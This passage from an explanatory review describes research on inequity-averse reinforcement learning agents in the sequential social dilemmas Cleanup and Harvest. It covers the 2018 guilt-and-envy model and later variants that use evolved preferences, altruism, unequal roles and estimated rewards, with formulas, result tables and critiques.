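uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

If δλ is 0.9, the two agents who take turns now get:

| Step | A's reward | B's reward | A's total | B's total | A's utility | B's utility |
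|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.05 |

A finishes with 0.21 and B with −0.11. Taking turns still brings a penalty, mostly for the agent who waited, but a much smaller one.

Agents would compare rewards from single steps if δλ were 0 and complete totals if it were 1. The original model left both possibilities open. In the repeated dollar game, if the totals fade by 10 per cent a round, a student with a β of 0.2 needs a discount factor of 0.21 to sustain giving, which is between the earlier thresholds for the two cases.

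The fading totals also change what α and β mean, because a lead of one apple keeps lowering the agent's reward until the lead has faded. If δλ is 0.975, the guilt adds up to 40β. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. With the same fading, even this small β would reduce an agent's reward by a total of 2 for getting one apple ahead of everyone else, which is twice the reward for the apple itself. These values are therefore not comparable with those that economists have measured in people.

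### Schelling diagrams and the definition

Four payoffs can describe a two-person dilemma, but with five players, a table of every combination of choices becomes unwieldy. Hughes and colleagues therefore use a diagram that the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). One curve, C(x), shows what a player earns by cooperating when x of the others cooperate, and the other, D(x), shows what the player earns by defecting.

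The payoff table for the four-person public goods game already contains both curves, which on a Schelling diagram are parallel lines 12 tokens apart.

Hughes and colleagues call a game with many steps a sequential social dilemma if some policies count as cooperating and others as defecting, and the following hold for n players:

- C(n − 1) > D(0), so everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
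- C(n − 1) > C(0), so a cooperator does better among cooperators than alone.
- D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), when x is large (greed), or both.

With two players, these conditions become R > P, R > S, and either P > S or T > R. They therefore cover Chicken and Assurance games as well as the prisoner's dilemma.

The diagram also shows how many players must cooperate for each cooperator to earn more than if everyone defected. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the smallest such number the minimum viable coalition. In the four-person game it is three, because each player earns 20 tokens if nobody contributes, while contributors earn 16 each if there are two of them and 24 each if there are three. A dilemma with a larger minimum generally takes more coordination to resolve.

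A sequential social dilemma is intertemporal if defecting is the best choice in the short run. More exactly, for every sufficiently small k, the policy that earns an individual the most over the next k steps is a defecting one, whatever policies the others have. In the fishery described earlier, the fisher who takes 10 extra fish is 10 ahead after one, two or three seasons, 4 ahead after four, and 6 behind after five. Taking the extra fish is therefore better than restraint over any period of up to four seasons. The definition does not involve discounting, so a patient player can face an intertemporal dilemma too.

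### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues built one public goods dilemma and one commons dilemma. In both, five agents move around a grid, see only a 15-by-15 window of it, and get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. They can also fire a beam that fines another agent. A successful fine reduces the reward of the agent that fired by 1 and the target's by 50.

In Cleanup, the public goods dilemma, apples grow in a field only if a river some distance away is clean enough. Waste builds up until it covers 40 per cent of the river, and apples grow more slowly as it does. The game starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow. An agent that leaves the field to clean the river earns nothing for its work, while the others can eat the apples.

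In Harvest, the commons dilemma, an apple grows back faster if there are other apples within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth in each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |

When an agent thins out a patch of apples, the patch regrows up to ten times more slowly, and eating the last apple destroys the patch permanently. The game ends after 1,000 steps. As in the fishery, each agent gains by eating quickly, but all of them share the later shortage.

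To check that both games were social dilemmas, the researchers trained agents under restrictions. In Harvest, cooperators could not take apples from sparse areas. In Cleanup, defectors could not clean. The resulting Schelling diagrams showed that both games met the conditions for a social dilemma. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) repeats the exercise for newer versions of the two games, with a language model in all five roles. In its version of Harvest, both greed and fear are motives to defect. In its version of Cleanup, only greed is, because a lone cleaner gets some apples while five defectors get almost none. That makes Cleanup more like Chicken than a prisoner's dilemma, and the difficulty is deciding who cleans.

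### What the agents learned

Agents with neither guilt nor envy did badly in both games. But when all five agents in Cleanup had guilt, two of them ended up cleaning consistently and the group collected many apples. Hughes and colleagues explain that a guilty agent soon discovers by trial and error that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce its guilt, because it produces apples for the others. This worked only when most of the group had guilt, since selfish agents could collect the apples without cleaning.

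Envy did not help in Cleanup. A fine can make staying in the apple field less profitable, but it does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, the results were reversed. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. Cooperation here means leaving apples uneaten, and whether an agent is ahead at any moment depends on where the apples are, so guilt is a poor guide to which apples to leave. A single envious agent, however, made the harvest sustainable by fining agents that overate until they learned to hold back.

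This protection greatly reduced the group's total reward. Each fine cancels the reward from 51 apples, so the total was far lower than the number of apples the group ate. People similarly lose money when they first punish free riders.

One enforcer may have been enough partly because it gave up only 0.02 units of reward for each unit it took from someone else, a tenth of the usual ratio in Fehr and Gächter's first experiments. At 0.02, a lone enforcer in a group of five would meet Fehr and Schmidt's condition for punishment in a public goods game with an α of only 0.09. Harvest is a different game, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the result might not hold if enforcers had to give up a more realistic amount.

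Hughes and colleagues also tested the agents in simple two-player games modelled on experiments in which people divide money with a stranger. Unlike selfish agents, guilty agents gave apples away even when this could only lower their own reward, and envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples, though they gained nothing by it.

### An early warning

A learning agent has to work out which of its actions led to which rewards. This is difficult when the harm comes late. If an agent eats the last apple in a patch, other apples fail to appear, perhaps hundreds of steps later. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion acts as an "early warning system". An agent that defects gets ahead of the others at once, so its own guilt or a fine from an envious agent penalizes it long before apples run short.

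In the fishery, a fisher who looks only three seasons ahead sees a gain of 10 extra fish and no loss. Suppose the fishers compare running totals that fade by 10 per cent a season. A fisher who takes the extra fish is then ahead by 10 fish in the first season, 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third, so the guilt adds up to 27.1β. If β is above 0.37, the guilt outweighs the 10 fish, and the fisher holds back even without knowing how fish breed.

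To test the idea, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality. The benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. This is good evidence that timing matters, because a delay leaves the sum of the penalties roughly unchanged for a given sequence of moves. If inequity aversion worked only by making defection less rewarding overall, late penalties should have worked almost as well as prompt ones.

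The penalties, however, depend only on inequality, which is a proxy for the distant harm. Agents would incur them just as quickly if getting ahead harmed nobody, and would incur none if everyone overharvested at the same rate.

### A model of the short run

The appendix to the 2018 paper gives a simple argument for why guilt and envy have such different effects. The argument applies to a large group over a period too short for any harm to appear. A cooperator earns c and a defector earns a higher amount, d, regardless of how many others cooperate. (The appendix uses α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of the main text. Here, α stands for envy and β for guilt, as usual.)

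If a share s of the group cooperates, the average payoff is d − s(d − c). A defector is ahead of this average by s(d − c), and guilt lowers the defector's payoff to

d − βs(d − c).

This is less than c if βs is above 1. With a β of 2, for example, cooperating is better once more than half the group cooperates. Guilt therefore creates a tipping point, as in an Assurance game, which fits the finding that most of the group had to feel guilt.

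Restraint helps nobody in the short run, so the condition also requires a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for people. With the running totals, a much smaller β is enough, because guilt accumulates over many steps. If δλ is 0.975, a β of 0.05 adds up to 2.

Envy works through fines. A cooperator is behind the average by (1 − s)(d − c). Suppose that envy and fines together cost a cooperator this gap multiplied by k and cost a defector the gap multiplied by a larger number, K. (This K is not Rapoport's index.) The two choices are equally good when

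(K − k) × (1 − s) = 1.

If K − k is 2.5, cooperating and defecting have equal payoffs when 60 per cent of the group cooperates. Fines make defecting the worse choice when fewer people cooperate, but are too light to deter it when more do. The group therefore settles on a mixture of cooperators and defectors, as in Chicken, and cooperation can start without a large number of cooperators.

This part of the argument assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors, which is what makes them useful. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. In Harvest, an agent that keeps away from the enforcer may also be leaving the apples alone, and enforcers have a reason not to fine one another because the one fined might retaliate. The argument also depends on what the agents learn first. Guilt works only if several agents cooperate early, which Hughes and colleagues say happens in Cleanup, while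 fines work only if there are early defectors to punish, as in Harvest.

### Limits of the 2018 agents

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are easy to exploit. Their agents also respond to past outcomes rather than predictions, which is a weakness in games where chance plays a large part. Someone also has to choose the right mixture of guilty, envious and selfish agents for each game, which is particularly hard when the agents have unequal opportunities.

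A NIPS reviewer of *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) suggested that guilt might be a bad idea for an agent that meets others its designer does not control. The reviewer also asked how much each type of agent earned in mixed groups, since evolution would favour the type that earned the most. A second reviewer thought the choice of games looked like cherry-picking and did not understand why the appendix used straight lines for its Schelling diagrams. The objection to the straight lines is fair, because in Harvest the gain from eating quickly could well depend on how many others are doing the same.

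### Letting preferences evolve

The question about evolution soon received an answer of sorts. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, stopped setting α and β by hand. They replaced the two penalties with a small neural network that takes all five agents' running totals as its input, with a fading factor of 0.975:

uᵢ = rᵢ + v₁ × max(0, W₁·e + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, W₂·e + b₂).

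Here e is the list of running totals, with the agent's own total first, and evolution sets all the other numbers. With two agents, inequity aversion is a special case of this formula in which one term measures how far the agent is behind, with v₁ = −α, and the other measures how far it is ahead, with v₂ = −β.

Agents played in groups of five drawn from a population of 50. Groups without social preferences scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. The Harvest score is what groups get by eating every apple as fast as they can. When each agent had its own network and evolution favoured the networks of the agents that earned the most, randomly formed groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.

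Cooperation emerged either when cooperative agents were matched with each other or when all five members of a group shared the same network and networks spread according to the group's total reward. Agents with shared networks did about as well as agents with hand-set inequity aversion, even in random groups. These simulations support the reviewer's point, since caring about others did not evolve in random groups when selection acted only on individual earnings.

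Inequity aversion did not always evolve, either. In Cleanup, one of the two terms shrank almost to zero, and Wang and colleagues interpret the other as agents finding it rewarding when others earned something. That is closer to Charness and Rabin's concern for the total payoff than to a dislike of inequality. In Harvest, both terms remained large and had opposite signs, so a more complicated preference seems to have been useful there.

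Wang and colleagues also tried replacing past rewards with each agent's expected future rewards. This generally worked less well and made learning less stable, probably because the agents' predictions are poor early in training.

### Adding altruism to fairness

An inequity-averse agent can narrow a gap in unproductive ways. In Cleanup, a free rider can leave some apples for the cleaner instead of helping to clean. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore combined a preference for equality with a wish for others to do well. For two agents, their function is

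u = [w × (own return)^ρ + (1 − w) × (other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The return is the discounted sum of rewards from the current step onwards, so the function does not count past rewards. The weight an agent gives itself is w, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. If ρ is 1, only the weighted sum matters.

In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set w to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. An agent with these values gets a utility of 5 if both agents have a return of 5, 2.2 if it has 9 and the other has 1, and 5.5 if it has 3 and the other has 7. It is therefore more generous than a strict egalitarian, whose utility would be highest with equal shares.

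Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents ten times with each method, counting an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times in 1,000 steps. In a difficult version of Cleanup, the cleaning beam failed half the time:

| Agents | Runs in which both cleaned | Joint reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Shared reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
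| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

In the normal version, both agents cleaned in six runs with the new function and in three with inequity aversion, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The new function also did better in Harvest, with a joint reward of 0.72 per step compared with 0.43 for inequity aversion, but each method was run from only one random starting point. The equality scores are more informative. On a scale where 1 means perfect equality, every method scored at least 0.88, and the selfish agents scored highest, at 0.99. Two agents that strip the orchard at the same speed earn equal rewards, so inequity aversion gives them no penalty for guilt or envy. Wei and colleagues found that altruism prevented overharvesting more effectively than fairness did.

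They concede that their agents rarely punish free riders and that an agent may receive credit for rewards it did not help produce. They also gave both agents the same preferences, so the comparison does not show how the new agents would fare against a selfish partner.

### Agents with unequal roles

Comparing rewards makes sense if the agents have the same opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how the comparison can mislead when they do not. In one example, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator three. Inequity aversion would then treat the defector as the victim because the defector's sentence is longer.

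Demir and colleagues first rescale each agent's running total to the range that the agent itself has experienced:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far)/(highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far).

On this scale, the exploited prisoner scores 0 and the defector scores 1. They also multiply α and β by a number φᵢ, which is larger for agents whose actions affect others more. They drop the assumption that every agent always sees everyone else's rewards. Instead, an agent observes the rewards of nearby agents and gets estimates of the others' rewards from them.

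They tested these changes with ten agents in a version of Harvest where the beam removes its target for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine. Five agents got 0.5 for an apple and five got 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind whatever they did and learned to stop moving because the penalties were so heavy, while the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. With the new method, both types harvested, fired less and earned more. In a two-agent game where agents collect coloured coins, the new agents learned to leave each other's coins alone sooner than ordinary inequity-averse agents did.

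Each method had ten training runs, but the new agents differed from the old ones in all three ways at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. The rescaling may also make an agent that others have always exploited seem to be doing well, because its scale is based only on the low rewards it has received.

### Agents that cannot see others' rewards

People can usually see what others do, but not how much they benefit from it. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) therefore hide each agent's rewards from the others. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same model to what another agent sees and does. In effect, it estimates what it would have earned in the other's place.

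These estimates replace the true rewards in the running totals. Mohamed and colleagues then add a look-ahead, so that agent i judges agent j by

xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + w × (future reward i would expect in j's position),

where eᵢⱼ is i's estimate of j's running total and w puts the two parts on the same scale. The purpose is to avoid misjudging cleaners. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor if only past rewards count, although apples are about to grow for it.

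The table shows average results from eight training runs, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest:

| Agents | Cleanup: group total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: group total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |
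| Wanting others to earn more, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |

In Cleanup, the new inequity-averse agents earned 40 per cent more than agents like those of Hughes and colleagues, despite having less information. Each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Agents whose objective simply favoured higher earnings for others produced the largest total, but they split into eaters and cleaners, and the poorest agent got nothing. The inequity-averse agents' total was about 12 per cent lower.

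The look-ahead probably contributed more to the improvement over the older agents than the missing information did. With true rewards and a strong dislike of being ahead, agents stopped eating altogether, so Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weak dislike instead.

The Harvest result casts doubt on the 2018 result. An average group total of −1,935 is possible only if agents keep fining one another, so enforcement must have turned into mutual retaliation. Results varied enormously between runs, with a 95 per cent interval from about −6,500 to 2,600. This was also not an exact replication, because the number of agents and the learning algorithm differed from the 2018 study. Still, the result suggests that envy is an unreliable way to protect a commons.

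The new inequity-averse agents avoided the feud because their envy was weaker, but they earned little more than selfish ones. In a control condition, agents that ignored the others and only rescaled their own rewards earned 302, slightly more than the 271 in the table. So there is no good evidence that inequity aversion helped in this version of Harvest.

The method also assumes that each agent still receives everything the others see and do during training, and in the main experiments an apple is worth the same to everyone. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the rest, the new agents still shared more evenly than those with access to true rewards, and the group totals were similar.

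Limiting the agents' view was more damaging. Cooperation among the new inequity-averse agents collapsed when they could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map, the same size used in the 2018 experiments. Mohamed and colleagues traced the failure to the look-ahead, because removing it partly restored cooperation. An agent now had to judge another's prospects from a view of a different part of the map, and agents with a strong aversion to being ahead reacted as if they were ahead when they were not.
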